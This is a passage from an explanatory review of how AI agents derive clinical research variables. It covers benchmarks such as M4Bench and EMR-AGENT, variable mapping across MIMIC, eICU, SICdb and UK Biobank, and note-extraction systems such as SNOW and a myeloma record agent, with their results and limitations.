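Urine output shows how one missing rule can affect many values. Suppose a patient has only ten hours of recordings and produces 45 mL of urine each hour. The total of 450 mL is below SOFA's daily threshold of 500 mL, so the patient would get 3 points for failing kidneys. At the same rate, the patient would produce 1,080 mL in a full day and get no points. M4's SOFA instructions prevent this error by requiring 24 hours of data before a rate is calculated. An agent without this rule will make the same mistake for every patient with a short record.

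Several well-known scores hardly improved because the agents already did well on them. Codex scored at least 0.94 without a skill on six of the eight tasks where its score rose least or fell. Ill and colleagues note that the models had probably seen the public code for these scores during training. The raw KDIGO task and the standard version of APS III, another severity score, are exceptions because their values stayed partly wrong even with instructions.

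The gains aren't fully comparable across tasks because the number of scored columns differs. MELD and the ventilation task have one each, so one wrong rule can ruin the whole score. The Charlson task has 19, so a mistake in one disease has little effect on the average. The average gain for MELD also doesn't show how much the Claude models differed. On the standard version, Sonnet gained 0.615 and Opus only 0.067.

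### Where the rows themselves were wrong

Most tasks call for a table with one row for every ICU stay or hospital admission, so the rows are easy to get right. Row errors were concentrated in three raw tasks (ventilation, suspected infection and Sepsis-3), where key F1 was between 0.68 and 0.87.

For ventilation, each row is a period of breathing support, and the agent has to decide when one period ends and another starts. The reference has 144,812 rows. GPT 5.4 Mini without a skill returned about 111,000 extra rows per run, and GPT 5.5 with a skill returned about 92,000 extra. A study that counted these rows would report far too many episodes of ventilation.

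For suspected infection, the kind of error depended on which tables the agents had. When they had the ready-made list of antibiotics, they returned almost exactly the right rows with or without a skill. The skill raised the score from 0.720 to 0.820, mainly by helping them pair each antibiotic with the right culture, and the share of rows with the correct culture time rose from 46% to 69%. When the agents had to rebuild the antibiotic list themselves, they made more errors in the rows they returned. The skill raised key F1 from 0.725 to 0.865, the largest improvement in rows on any task.

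The Sepsis-3 result is more worrying. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a SOFA score that indicates organ failure. The reference contains 41,296 ICU stays, fewer than half of those in MIMIC-IV, so a row error puts the wrong patients in the cohort. Codex scored only 0.356 without a skill and 0.391 with one. Key F1 fell by 0.089 with the skill, so instructions that fixed many individual values made the selection of patients worse.

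Sepsis is hard to derive partly because it depends on other derived variables, each of which can be wrong. *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with questions about 63 clinical concepts in MIMIC-IV. The agents could query the database but received no definitions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the reference. The study grouped the concepts by the number of steps in the longest chain of derived tables behind each one.

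| Model | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4% | 51.0% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 54.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.1% | 47.8% | 36.7% |

Some of these failures must be differences in definition rather than mistakes. Ossowski and colleagues warn that grading an underspecified question against one fixed answer gives misleading accuracy figures, but this part of their test grades questions that way. The decline is still informative because every added step brings more chances to choose a different rule or write faulty code.

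### Clinical rules, coding skill and knowledge of the database

Ill and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the skills helped. On ten tasks, agents with a skill written for a different task scored 0.554 and agents with no skill scored 0.553, so extra text alone made no difference.

On the same ten tasks, other agents received the reference code in SQL, the usual language for database queries. They got about as many values right on average as agents given the right skill, a set of written instructions (0.837 compared with 0.833). But 49 of 100 runs with the code passed every strict check, compared with 7 of 100 with the skill. The agents couldn't always copy the code, because in the raw tasks it refers to intermediate tables that the researchers had removed.

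A further control used complete written rules without item codes or advice about the database. Here the researchers used eight tasks, including these four.

| Task | No instructions | Plain rules | Full skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine output, raw | 0.372 | 0.802 | 0.843 |
| Ventilation periods, standard | 0.536 | 0.528 | 0.782 |
| Suspected infection, standard | 0.720 | 0.932 | 0.820 |
| Sepsis-3, raw | 0.356 | 0.400 | 0.391 |
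| Average of all eight tasks | 0.606 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

On average, the plain rules accounted for 0.162 of the total gain of 0.186, or 87%. The remaining 0.024 could be due to chance. This result strongly supports writing the rules down, but the exact share depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Derivations with large gains are overrepresented in both sets of control tasks. On the ten tasks used for the SQL control, for example, skills added 0.280, compared with 0.056 on the other 18.

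M4Bench partly supports the common view that preparing clinical data takes both medical and programming expertise. Agents that could already code well still lacked many of the rules, and GPT 5.4 Mini with a skill (0.802) outscored GPT 5.5 without one (0.767). With the same kind of instructions, gpt-oss-20b only went from 0.085 to 0.094, which suggests that rules are of little use to a model that can't turn them into working code. The evidence for this last point is thin because it comes from one model on eight tasks, in a setup that didn't meet the researchers' own standards for isolation, and the uncertainty range includes a gain of almost 0.09.

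The results also suggest that "medical expertise" is too broad a label for what the agents were missing. Many of the rules that helped are conventions, such as taking the earliest culture, which a doctor could not deduce from medical training. The experiment did not compare clinician-reviewed skills with unreviewed ones, so it can't show how much the review contributed. For ventilation, the plain rules didn't help, while the full skill added about 0.25. The full skill also includes advice about the database, which neither a doctor nor a programmer would have without experience of MIMIC-IV. For suspected infection, though, the plain rules did better than the full skill, so more detail isn't always an improvement.

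Tested functions may help weaker models more than written instructions do. Ossowski and colleagues had a language model turn clinical guidelines into Python functions, one for each concept. Each function ran on about 100 labelled cases, and the model revised it until at least 90% of its answers were correct or no attempts remained. With the finished functions, a small Qwen model's accuracy on new cases rose from 38.1% to 45.3%, and the larger models improved too. A shared function also gives every study the same answer for the same patient. However, a function can pass the test with up to 10% of its answers wrong, and every study that uses it will repeat those errors.

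The agents in M4Bench may have relied on their memory of MIMIC-IV, one of the most widely used hospital databases. To test this, the researchers gave GPT 5.4 Mini two altered versions of the database that held the same data, one with disguised names and one with rearranged tables. Without skills, its score fell from 0.637 on the original to about 0.56 on both. Skills still added 0.135 with disguised names and 0.110 with rearranged tables, compared with 0.157 on the original, so their instructions help even when the database looks unfamiliar. The test doesn't measure memorisation exactly, because a rearranged database may be harder to use, and the runs with and without skills took place in different months.

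### Problems with the answer key

The main reason to be cautious about M4Bench scores is that they measure agreement with community code that has known clinical flaws. The clinicians who reviewed the tasks found that the code's broad rule for cultures labels too many patients as having a suspected infection, an error that carries over to Sepsis-3. The calculation of blood-pressure drugs leaves out angiotensin II, and APS III has known discrepancies in how it scores breathing and oxygen. An agent could lose points for correcting one of these flaws. Ill and colleagues kept the code because changing it would have meant rerunning the affected tasks, and they plan to add answers that clinicians have agreed on.

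Published research can have the same flaws. *External validation of a modified cardiovascular sequential organ failure assessment score*, a study of MIMIC-IV patients with suspected infection, took its SOFA scores from existing code. It lists missing data and the omission of angiotensin II among its limitations.

The skills also came largely from the same public code as the answers. They contain no results, but they give the agent the conventions that the reference follows. Part of the gain therefore comes from knowing those conventions better rather than from better clinical judgment. This matters less in practice, since a research team also wants an agent to follow its chosen conventions, but a score of 0.839 doesn't mean the agent's work was 84% clinically correct.

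The four reviewing clinicians are co-authors of the benchmark, so nobody independent has confirmed that its tasks and skills are sound. Because 26 of the 28 tasks use data from one Boston hospital, the results provide little evidence about hospitals that record care differently. M4Bench also barely covers the separate problem of matching variables between databases.

Score definitions also change. M4Bench uses the 1996 SOFA score, but *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) introduced new thresholds and added modern treatments. Researchers have already calculated the new score on the same release of MIMIC-IV, in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*. A request for "the SOFA score" could now mean either version.

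### What to declare before coding

Ill and colleagues recommend deciding what each row represents, along with the identifiers, time windows, measurement units, sources and rules for missing values and ties, before an agent writes any code. A written specification for a table of SOFA scores on the first day in intensive care might begin like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | SOFA of 1996, not SOFA-2 |
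| Row unit and identifier | one row per ICU stay, identified by stay number |
| Time window | from ICU admission up to, but not including, hour 24 |
| Sources | arterial blood samples only; respiratory support means invasive ventilation |
| Units | drug doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute, using the first measured weight |
| Missing values | leave the organ's score empty and add a column that counts missing organs |
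| Several values | take the worst, but use the last coma score before sedation |

Some of these choices differ from M4's, and another team could reasonably change them again. If the specification doesn't cover a case, the agent should report the choice instead of making it silently.

Ill and colleagues also recommend checking the finished table for missing, duplicate and extra rows, an implausible cohort size and values outside the possible range. These checks take little effort and could expose errors like the 111,000 extra ventilation periods. They would miss many of the other failures, because most failed runs had largely the right rows and a wrong SOFA component is usually still a number from 0 to 4. To catch those errors, someone has to work out the answers for a few difficult patients by hand and compare them with the agent's. Good candidates are a patient whose noradrenaline dose is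 close to 0.1, one with only ten hours of urine recordings, and one with several cultures around the same antibiotic.

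## Selecting patients and matching variables across databases

M4Bench tests agents almost entirely within one hospital's database. A study that combines hospitals also has to find each variable in every database, where its name, code and unit may differ. A common data model helps only after someone has done this matching. EMR-AGENT, a system of two AI agents, takes on both the matching and the selection of patients. (EMR stands for electronic medical record, which here means the same as EHR.)

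### The same measurement under different names

In MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, heart rate has the code 211. In SICdb, a database from Salzburg, Austria, it is named HeartRateECG, and in eICU it has its own column, *heartrate*. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) use this example in *EMR-AGENT* to explain why researchers usually write separate code for each database.

One database can also have several codes for the same measurement. The Boston hospital changed its bedside charting system in 2008, so MIMIC-III has another heart-rate code, 220045, for later patients. An agent that finds only code 211 will return a normal-looking table in which thousands of patients seem to have no recorded heart rate.

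Other codes look right but refer to a different specimen or device. SICdb, for example, has one glucose code for the blood-gas machine and another for the central laboratory. For glucose the difference is usually small, but for oxygen it is large enough to change a SOFA score. *TWICE* (2026), a paper on a model that forecasts how intensive-care patients will fare, used the recorded specimen to sort MIMIC-IV's blood-gas results into arterial and venous codes. Blood pressure readings from a cuff and from a tube in an artery can also differ in the same patient at the same moment.

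Sometimes databases even record different substances to measure the same thing. American laboratories usually report urea nitrogen, which is only the nitrogen in urea, while many European ones report urea itself. A urea nitrogen of 20 mg/dL corresponds to about 43 mg/dL of urea. If an agent matched the two without converting them, the European patients' kidney function would look much worse than it was.

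### How the two agents search

Both agents start with a request in plain English, a list of the database's tables and columns with sample values, the database's manual and a short memo from clinical experts. Each agent then picks the tables it needs and writes a guideline that explains those tables and lists what the agent still has to find out.

The cohort agent then fills the gaps in the guideline. In one example, it has to select male patients, but the guideline lacks the database's code for "Male". The agent runs several small queries, finds that the code is 23 and adds it to the guideline. It can do this up to ten times, with up to five queries each time, before it writes the query that selects the patients and their features. If that query has a syntax error, the agent rewrites it. If the query uses a missing column or returns nothing, the agent goes back to choosing tables. It accepts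 any query that runs and returns valid output, so this process doesn't catch silent errors.

The mapping agent looks for one variable at a time. It first searches for a column with the variable's name. If it finds none, it lists every distinct combination of code, name and unit that could be relevant and scores each one's similarity to the request from 0 to 100. It drops candidates below 80, scores the rest again and keeps those that reach a limit chosen by the user (90 in the tests). A lower limit finds more of the right codes but also lets in more wrong ones. The agent compares candidates using their names and units but not the measured values, so it couldn't detect that temperatures labelled as Celsius were mostly around 98.

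### Seven cohorts and 56 variables

Lee and colleagues gave the cohort agent seven requests and ran each one ten times per database. One request was for men aged 19 to 29 with a recorded discharge time, which matches 1,303 ICU stays in MIMIC-III, 4,797 in eICU and 428 in SICdb. Another was for men aged 19 to 30 with at least 15 bicarbonate results from arterial blood. None of the requests involved a diagnosis or a drug, so they were much simpler than the study that Ostropolets and colleagues asked nine human teams to rebuild.

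The mapping agent had to find 56 vital signs and laboratory tests, and it ran three times on each database. The correct answers were 126 codes in MIMIC-III, 53 in eICU and 87 in SICdb.

The main measure was the F1 score, which falls when an agent misses correct items or returns wrong ones. If the answer key has six codes and the agent returns five, three of them correct, F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (6 + 5), or about 0.55. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including tests with parts of the system removed.

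| Task and version | MIMIC-III | eICU | SICdb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, full system | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.814 |
| Patients, best baseline | 0.749 | 0.524 | 0.503 |
| Patients, no exploratory queries | 0.916 | 0.898 | 0.795 |
| Patients, no error feedback | 0.688 | 0.624 | 0.617 |
| Patients, no manual or memo | 0.844 | 0.917 | 0.748 |
| Codes, full system | 0.516 | 0.648 | 0.536 |
| Codes, best baseline | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.218 |
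| Codes, no manual or memo | 0.336 | 0.322 | 0.138 |

The system selected patients far better than it matched codes. But three of the seven selection requests depended on laboratory tests, and the researchers gave the system the correct codes for these. The selection scores therefore don't apply to a study in which the agent has to find the codes itself.

Error feedback contributed much more to the cohort scores than exploratory queries did, so most of the benefit of querying the database repeatedly came from repairing queries that had visibly failed. But without exploration, accuracy on the requested features in SICdb fell from 0.794 to 0.602.

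The average cohort scores also don't show how uneven the runs were. If the reported standard errors cover all 70 runs per database, the eICU scores varied about as much as they could for an average of 0.929, which would mean that most runs were almost perfect and a few were almost completely wrong. A failed run that returns a plausible list of the wrong patients is harder to spot than one that returns nothing.

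The baselines are weak. No existing system did quite the same task, so Lee and colleagues adapted ReAct, a general method for agents, and three methods for turning questions into database queries. All received the same manuals and memos. But the code for one baseline splits each request wherever "and" appears, so "Include both Female and Male patients" becomes two separate conditions. That baseline scored 0.04 or less on every database.

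### Mapping errors and a doubtful answer key

Lee and colleagues do not break down the mapping errors by type, but the design makes some mistakes likely, such as missing one of several valid codes, choosing a code for the wrong specimen, or returning a code for a variable that the database doesn't contain. Without the step that matches candidates by name, the F1 score fell to 0.07 in eICU and to zero in the other two databases.

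However, some of the mismatches may not be mistakes. The 56 variables include both "Oxygen [Partial pressure] in Arterial blood" and "Oxygen measurement, partial pressure, arterial", which mean the same thing. The answer key marks the first as absent from eICU and the second as present, so an agent that sensibly gives the same eICU entry for both will lose credit for one of them.

The list also specifies creatinine in moles per volume, but MIMIC-III and eICU record it in mg/dL, a mass per volume. The key lists creatinine as present in both databases, so an agent that took the requested unit literally would miss it. The mapping agent only finds codes, so even if it returns the code for creatinine, someone still has to convert the values.

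The rule for repeated ICU stays is also ambiguous. In one request, the agent must exclude a "stay with multiple ICU stays", which could refer to stays within one hospital admission or over a patient's lifetime. The researchers checked their reference code by reproducing two earlier cohorts with rules of this kind. The MIMIC-III rule applied to stays within one admission and removed 5,644 of 55,830 stays, or about 10%. The eICU rule excluded "more than one ICU stay" and removed 96,941 of 193,153, or about half. Differences between the hospitals and in earlier exclusions may explain part of the gap.

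### The experts behind the automation

Experts wrote the memos in the prompts for EMR-AGENT's agents, although Lee and colleagues describe the system as working "without manual rule crafting or expert intervention". According to Lee and colleagues, the memos contain the rules that the experts followed when they built the test. Two doctors, two nurses and another clinical expert made the reference mappings.

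Under the mapping memo, the agent must use one eICU table for laboratory tests, another for invasive vital signs and a third for non-invasive ones, and ignore the nurses' charts. For SICdb, the memo lists the tables to search and the columns that hold the codes. These instructions settle many of the choices that make mapping difficult and steer the agent towards those in the answer key.

Removing both the manual and the memo cut the mapping score in SICdb from 0.536 to 0.138. The experiment didn't remove them separately, so the manual may account for much of the loss. Selecting patients depended less on expert help. The agent scored 0.814 on that task in SICdb even though the cohort memo was empty.

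A research team could reasonably write a short memo, which is still far less work than writing a complete program for each database. The evidence supports the claim that agents can replace much of the database-specific code, but not that they can work without experts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the system is a supportive tool whose output qualified professionals need to validate. They add that programs written for one database can be almost perfectly accurate.

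SICdb was also meant to test the system on unfamiliar data, because the version used in the paper came out in September 2024, after the model's training data ended. But the paper's citation for the database is from 2023, so the model may have seen descriptions of an earlier version.

The choice of model made a large difference. On SICdb, Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the mapping score to 0.63 but selected patients about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.80). Llama-3.1-70B scored only 0.14 on mapping and 0.18 on patient selection. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones would probably do better, though they wouldn't fix the inconsistencies in the answer key.

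### Searching the UK Biobank dictionary

Researchers using UK Biobank, which follows about half a million British volunteers, have to decide which of its thousands of fields represent a concept such as depression or heavy drinking. They don't have to reconcile the codes of many hospitals, because UK Biobank has one public data dictionary. For *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of disease histories, researchers selected 2,613 fields, including 1,127 for the onset of diseases and 1,127 for the source of those diagnoses.

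*An Agentic System for Automated Data Curation and Analysis in Large-Scale Biobanks* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part system. A language model searches the dictionary and turns a clinical or lifestyle concept into rules that a computer can apply. An analysis agent then follows the statistical analysis plan and writes a report. The researchers validated the system by using it to define and analyse several clinical and lifestyle screeners, which are short sets of questions or measurements that flag a possible problem.

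An analysis can finish even if the system didn't choose the best fields. It may have used self-reported diagnoses where hospital records were more suitable, or overlooked a relevant question. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biobank for testing AI scientists, treats such choices as scientific decisions that can change what a genetic study finds.

Measuring how often a system chooses wrongly requires an independent set of answers to compare against. Di reports such a test in *An Agentic Approach to Phenotype Mapping from Rare Disease Surveys*. The system tested, GenOMA, is an agent that turns patients' survey responses into standard descriptions of their condition. Its F1 score was 0.96 on each of three datasets. This task is narrower than searching UK Biobank, so the score can't be used to judge the accuracy of Jeong and colleagues' system.

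### Following blood pressure through both systems

Suppose a researcher asks each system for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading. In eICU, the mapping agent finds one column for pressures from an arterial tube and another for cuff readings, and both fit the request. In UK Biobank, a search can find separate fields for automatic and manual readings. Each field can contain readings from several visits per person, with two readings per visit.

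A rule for high blood pressure also needs a threshold and a way to combine the readings. If a volunteer's readings are 144 and 134 and the threshold is 140, the first reading counts as high but the average, 139, does not. For fields that did not record diseases, *TRAIL-UKB* kept only the first entry from the first visit, because so many of the others were missing. Under that rule, this volunteer would be classified as having high blood pressure.

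| Point to inspect | EMR-AGENT | UK Biobank system | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | systolic pressure | high blood pressure | Are the device and threshold clear? |
| Candidates | columns or codes, with names and units | fields in the dictionary | Is a relevant one missing? |
| Rule | codes that score at least 90 | fields, visits and cut-offs | Do they measure the same thing? |
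| Finished values | pressures from each database | one value per volunteer | Are the range and share missing plausible? |

The list of candidates is the best place to catch an omission, but EMR-AGENT filters out low-scoring candidates to keep the list short. A reviewer who sees only the filtered list can reject a wrong code but may never learn that the agent dropped a correct one. It would be better to lower the score cutoff for review and keep the rejected candidates with their scores. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) maps concepts from medical studies to fields in another large cohort. It has a useful convention of labeling a match "tentative" when no field clearly fits or several might, and requiring a note on the reason and the possible alternatives.

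Other recent projects also limit what the language model can decide. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial patient records for testing AI, the software never accepts a diagnosis code on the model's suggestion alone and matches laboratory tests without a language model. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) tests agents on several databases, including MIMIC-IV and eICU, but its researchers wrote the mappings for each database in advance.

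Even careful systems map some terms differently from a human reviewer. *EHR2Trace* (2026) describes software that converted 846.4 million entries from MIMIC-IV and two private hospital datasets. Among the terms it resolved, 93.8% matched the concept that a reviewer chose. At that rate, a study with 50 variables would have about three that differed from the reviewer's choice. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that language models map rare tumours, old local codes and notes in minority languages less reliably than common English terms. It recommends recording the model, its version, its confidence and the reviewer for each mapping.

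Comparing the finished values across databases can expose further mistakes. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) maps eICU to MIMIC-IV and compares how often each variable appears, along with its low, middle and high values. Most medians were close, but lactate was available for 36% of eICU stays and 68% of MIMIC-IV stays. Such a gap could mean that doctors order the test less often or that the mapping missed a code, so someone has to check the original entries. Comparing values would reveal an unconverted creatinine unit, but it could easily miss a mix-up between cuff and arterial blood pressure, whose values fall in the same range.

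## Extracting variables from clinical notes

Many facts a study needs are recorded only in free text, not as codes or measurements. A billing code can show that a man has prostate cancer, but only the pathologist's report describes how much of each tissue sample the cancer fills. Notes also record symptoms, a doctor's reasons for stopping a drug, and whether a child lost consciousness after a fall. Even a simple fact can take several forms. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) give the example of smoking, which could mean that a patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to quit.

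Free text also causes problems that are rare in coded data. Suppose researchers studying blood cancer need to know when each patient took the drug lenalidomide and whether the patient developed neuropathy (nerve damage). The examples in this table are invented.

| What the record contains | Wrong value | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "No sign of neuropathy" | neuropathy: yes | negation |
| "Lenalidomide 25 mg daily" in letters from March, June and September, though the patient stopped in May | on the drug in September | copied text |
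| A scan report with "stable disease" and a clinic letter from the same week with "progressing" | whichever the agent finds first | conflicting reports |
| "Started lenalidomide six weeks after transplant", with the transplant on 10 January | the date of the letter, not 21 February | relative date |
| Nothing about neuropathy | neuropathy: no | silence |

Symptoms that a note doesn't mention are especially hard to interpret. If neuropathy is missing, the doctor may have asked about it and found nothing worth writing down, or may never have asked. In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, a language model recorded pain, breathlessness and impaired mobility as either present or absent, which leaves no separate value for notes that don't mention them. The model also rated each patient's physical condition from 0 to 100. A reviewer would find this rating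 harder to check than a mention of pain, because no sentence in the note will confirm a rating of 60.

Language models usually find facts that the text states plainly. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes a test in which five models averaged over 96% accuracy on prostate scan reports, although scores varied by about 5% with the doctor's writing style. In a breast cancer study covered by another review, *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology*, GPT-4 extracted 26 variables with 97.1% accuracy and cut the median time from 15.5 minutes to 1.2. Even at that accuracy, each patient's row contains an average of 0.75 wrong values, and if errors fell at random, fewer than half the rows would be completely correct. The tutorial *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* warns that the same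 model can also return different values when it is run on the same note again.

### SNOW and the recurrence of prostate cancer

SNOW (Scalable Note-to-Outcome Workflow) is a system of language-model agents that choose which variables to extract and then extract them. Its developers tested it on 147 patients with prostate cancer, using the variables to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

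Clinicians first did the same job by hand, reading the notes and biopsy reports, deciding which details mattered and recording them for every patient. A prostate biopsy takes narrow samples, called cores, from different parts of the gland. The pathologist grades the two most common cancer patterns in a sample on a scale of 1 to 5, then adds the two grades to get the Gleason score. A higher score means a more aggressive cancer.

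SNOW divides this work among specialised agents:

- The discovery agent proposes variables and how to define them.
- The extraction agent reads each patient's text and fills in the values.
- The validation agent checks the results.
- The post-processing agent prepares the values for analysis.
- The aggregation agent combines them, for example by finding the highest Gleason score in any part of the prostate.

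An early version of SNOW produced five variables for each of 14 prostate regions and 11 for the whole gland, a total of 81 columns per patient.

The developers added each set of variables to a baseline of structured data and fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient whose cancer returned than to one whose cancer did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They split the patients into thirds and predicted recurrence in each third with a model fitted to the other two, so that no model was tested on patients used to fit it. They repeated this 50 times with different splits.

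SNOW's variables gave an average AUC of 0.767 ± 0.041, and the clinicians' gave 0.762 ± 0.026. In the early version of the analysis, the clinicians' variables did slightly better.

| Variables in the early analysis | AUC |
|---|---|
| Baseline only | 0.691 ± 0.079 |
| Baseline plus values a language model extracted from clinicians' instructions | 0.732 ± 0.051 |
| Baseline plus SNOW | 0.761 ± 0.046 |
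| Baseline plus clinicians' own values | 0.771 ± 0.036 |

The change of order matters little, because both gaps are much smaller than the variation between splits. But all the splits reuse the same 147 people, so the ± figures don't measure how much the results might vary with other patients. The test is too small to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

The developers also tried six simpler ways to turn text into numbers, from counting words to using older language models, but none improved on the baseline. These methods produce many inputs, which are hard to use with so few patients.

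SNOW took 12 hours to fill the whole table, not counting setup, and clinicians spent 5 hours overseeing it during that time. The developers estimate that the manual method required about 48 times as much expert effort, which implies roughly 240 hours.

SNOW's developers then ran it on 2,084 MIMIC-IV patients with one type of heart failure, without adapting it to the new task. Its variables gave an AUC of 0.851 ± 0.008 for death within 30 days and 0.763 ± 0.003 for death within a year, better than the baseline and the simpler text methods. Manual extraction was impractical for so many patients, so this test has no clinician-made table for comparison. The notes also include discharge summaries, so the results apply only to a model that doctors would use after those summaries are written.

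### Useful predictions from doubtful values

In the prostate results, SNOW's variables predicted recurrence as well as the clinicians' did. This is good evidence that SNOW extracted a lot of real information, because such a result would be very unlikely if it had misread most of the reports. For a team that only wants to predict risk, this result matters most.

A matching AUC doesn't show that SNOW's individual values are correct. If SNOW recorded half the true percentage of cancer in every sample, the regression could double the weight of that column and make the same predictions. Many of the columns also overlap, so a wrong Gleason score in one region may have little effect on the predictions when the highest score and the number of cancerous regions are right. And since SNOW chose its own variables, its table could differ from the clinicians' table and still produce a matching AUC.

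Several of SNOW's early instructions could produce misleading values. Under one, the agent records intraductal carcinoma, a sign of aggressive disease, as present if the phrase appears in the description of any region. Taken literally, this would also count "no intraductal carcinoma". If the phrase doesn't appear, the agent records zero, whether or not the pathologist looked for the carcinoma. Another instruction defines the total number of cores as the number of regions sampled, which is too low if more than one core was taken from a region.

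Adding grades combined from several regions can also give the wrong Gleason score. If one region has a score of 4 + 3 and another has 3 + 4, SNOW correctly records 4 as the highest first grade, 4 as the highest second grade and 7 as the highest total. A researcher who adds the first two columns will get 8, a score that neither region has.

A variable can also be accurate but reflect what the doctor chose to write rather than the patient's condition. Feng and colleagues used an agent to find questions whose answers would predict brain injury in children with head trauma. They started with notes from two emergency departments in California on 400 children who had a brain injury and 400 who did not. The agent's first-round model had an AUC of 0.92, and one of its five questions was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale. The agent may have answered this correctly for every child,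 but doctors are probably more likely to write down a coma score when they are worried.

The clinical team noticed the problem and told the agent to ask only about things "the patient" had. It also removed children with earlier scan results, because a known brain bleed revealed the diagnosis. The AUC fell to 0.90, but because the team made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the writing habit had contributed to the earlier, higher AUC.

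The second model was odd in a different way, because a normal coma score in children aged two or older raised the predicted risk. Feng and colleagues then required the direction of each effect to match the one the language model gave based on clinical knowledge. This makes the model more plausible, but it doesn't check whether the agent read the notes correctly.

### Questions about years of myeloma treatment

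Comparing an agent's answers with experts' answers tests the values more directly. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) did this for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that patients often live with for years. The researchers' hospital in Munich had treated 811 myeloma patients since 2001 and held 44,962 documents about them. The researchers selected 100 of these patients and asked five questions about each.

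Two oncologists from a group of four independently answered each question, and could abstain if the documents did not clearly support an answer. They agreed on 326 of the 500 questions, and a senior haematologist settled another 143. The researchers dropped the remaining 31, including 29 on which both oncologists had abstained. This is a reasonable way to build an answer key, but it removes some of the questions where an agent is most likely to mistake missing information for a "no".

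The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that ran inside the hospital. For each question, it planned its searches, looked up reports and laboratory values, and kept track of what was still missing. It also chose about seven of 42 written skills like those in M4Bench. Some skills deal with conflicting reports. For example, the most recent document overrides older ones, and a treatment the patient received overrides a plan to give it. The rule that favors recent documents can fail when text is copied, because an old drug list pasted into a new letter carries the new date. Moll and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

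The agent agreed with the experts 80.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 83.1%). The same model scored 75.8% when given as much of the record as would fit in its input, and 75.7% in a system that searched repeatedly but had no skills (written instructions) or overall plan. Adding the skills to the repeated search raised the score to 79.0%, which was not significantly different from the agent's. Most of the gain therefore came from the skills.

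The agent's advantage grew as the questions became harder.

| Type of question | Agent | Gain over whole record | Gain over search with skills | Two oncologists, before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact, such as a current drug | 86.5% | +1.5 points | −1.5 points | 83.3% |
| Combine several dates or documents | 79.7% | +4.0 points | +1.9 points | 74.6% |
| Apply a clinical rule, such as eligibility for a treatment | 66.9% | +11.2 points | +5.4 points | 61.4% |

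Only the 11.2-point gain in the table was statistically significant. The last column shows that experts found the same questions hard. It doesn't show that the agent was better than the doctors, because it measures how often the two oncologists agreed with each other, while the agent's score measures agreement with the final answer. On the ten patients with the longest records, which take the most time to read by hand, the agent scored 76.9%, about 10 points more than the search with skills, but ten patients are too few to confirm this advantage.

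The agent's advantage almost disappeared with the strongest base models. Moll and colleagues tried five models that could run inside the hospital, and the agent outperformed the other methods with three of them. With Gemma 4 31B, repeated search scored 82.4% and the agent 81.6%. With one of the Qwen models, their scores differed by 0.3 points. Switching to Gemma helped at least as much as building the agent did. The researchers could not test the leading commercial models because privacy rules kept the records inside the hospital.

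Moll and colleagues also tried the agent, without changes, on 20 myeloma patients from MIMIC-IV. It agreed with the experts on 84.9% of 89 questions (confidence interval 77.8% to 91.2%), compared with 84.2% for the search with skills and 74.1% for the whole record. The rough ranking was the same in another language and at another hospital, which is encouraging, but they don't regard this as external validation. The confidence intervals all overlap, and the patients came from intensive care and had fewer documents and shorter follow-up than patients at a specialist cancer clinic. The simplest questions were also a weak test, since the correct answer to 72.5% of them was "False" and an agent that always gave this answer would have scored well.

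### Errors hidden by an average

To see how serious the mistakes were, the haematologist reviewed all 115 answers that differed from the key in one run. In 50 of them, the agent's answer was defensible or the key was wrong. Another 57 were errors, or 12.2% of all the questions. Counted in a similar way, the oncologists disagreed with each other on 13.6% of the questions before review. However, 33 of the agent's 57 errors could have changed a treatment decision, compared with 12 of the 64 disagreements between oncologists. The haematologist had also written the questions and settled the key, but a second reviewer who rechecked 46 cases without seeing the first ratings mostly agreed with them.

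Serious errors were about as common on easy questions as on hard ones. They affected 14 of the 200 single-fact questions (7.0%), 12 of the 179 that required combining several documents (6.7%) and 7 of the 90 that required applying a clinical rule (7.8%). A team that trusted the agent with simple questions because of its 86.5% score would still get a serious error in about one answer in 14.

A genuine citation doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Reviewers examined 48 answers that differed from the answer key and found that the cited documents fully supported at least half of them. Some of these answers may have been right, but others could have relied on a document that a later one contradicted. When the citations gave no support at all, it was usually because the agent had failed to find the relevant document.

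The scoring is also designed to accept "never given" and "not documented" as the same answer when the record has no evidence of a treatment, so it doesn't catch errors where an agent confuses the two. Treating them as the same may be good enough for a summary of the file, but in a study that compares patients who took a drug with patients who never did, it could put someone treated at another hospital in the wrong group.

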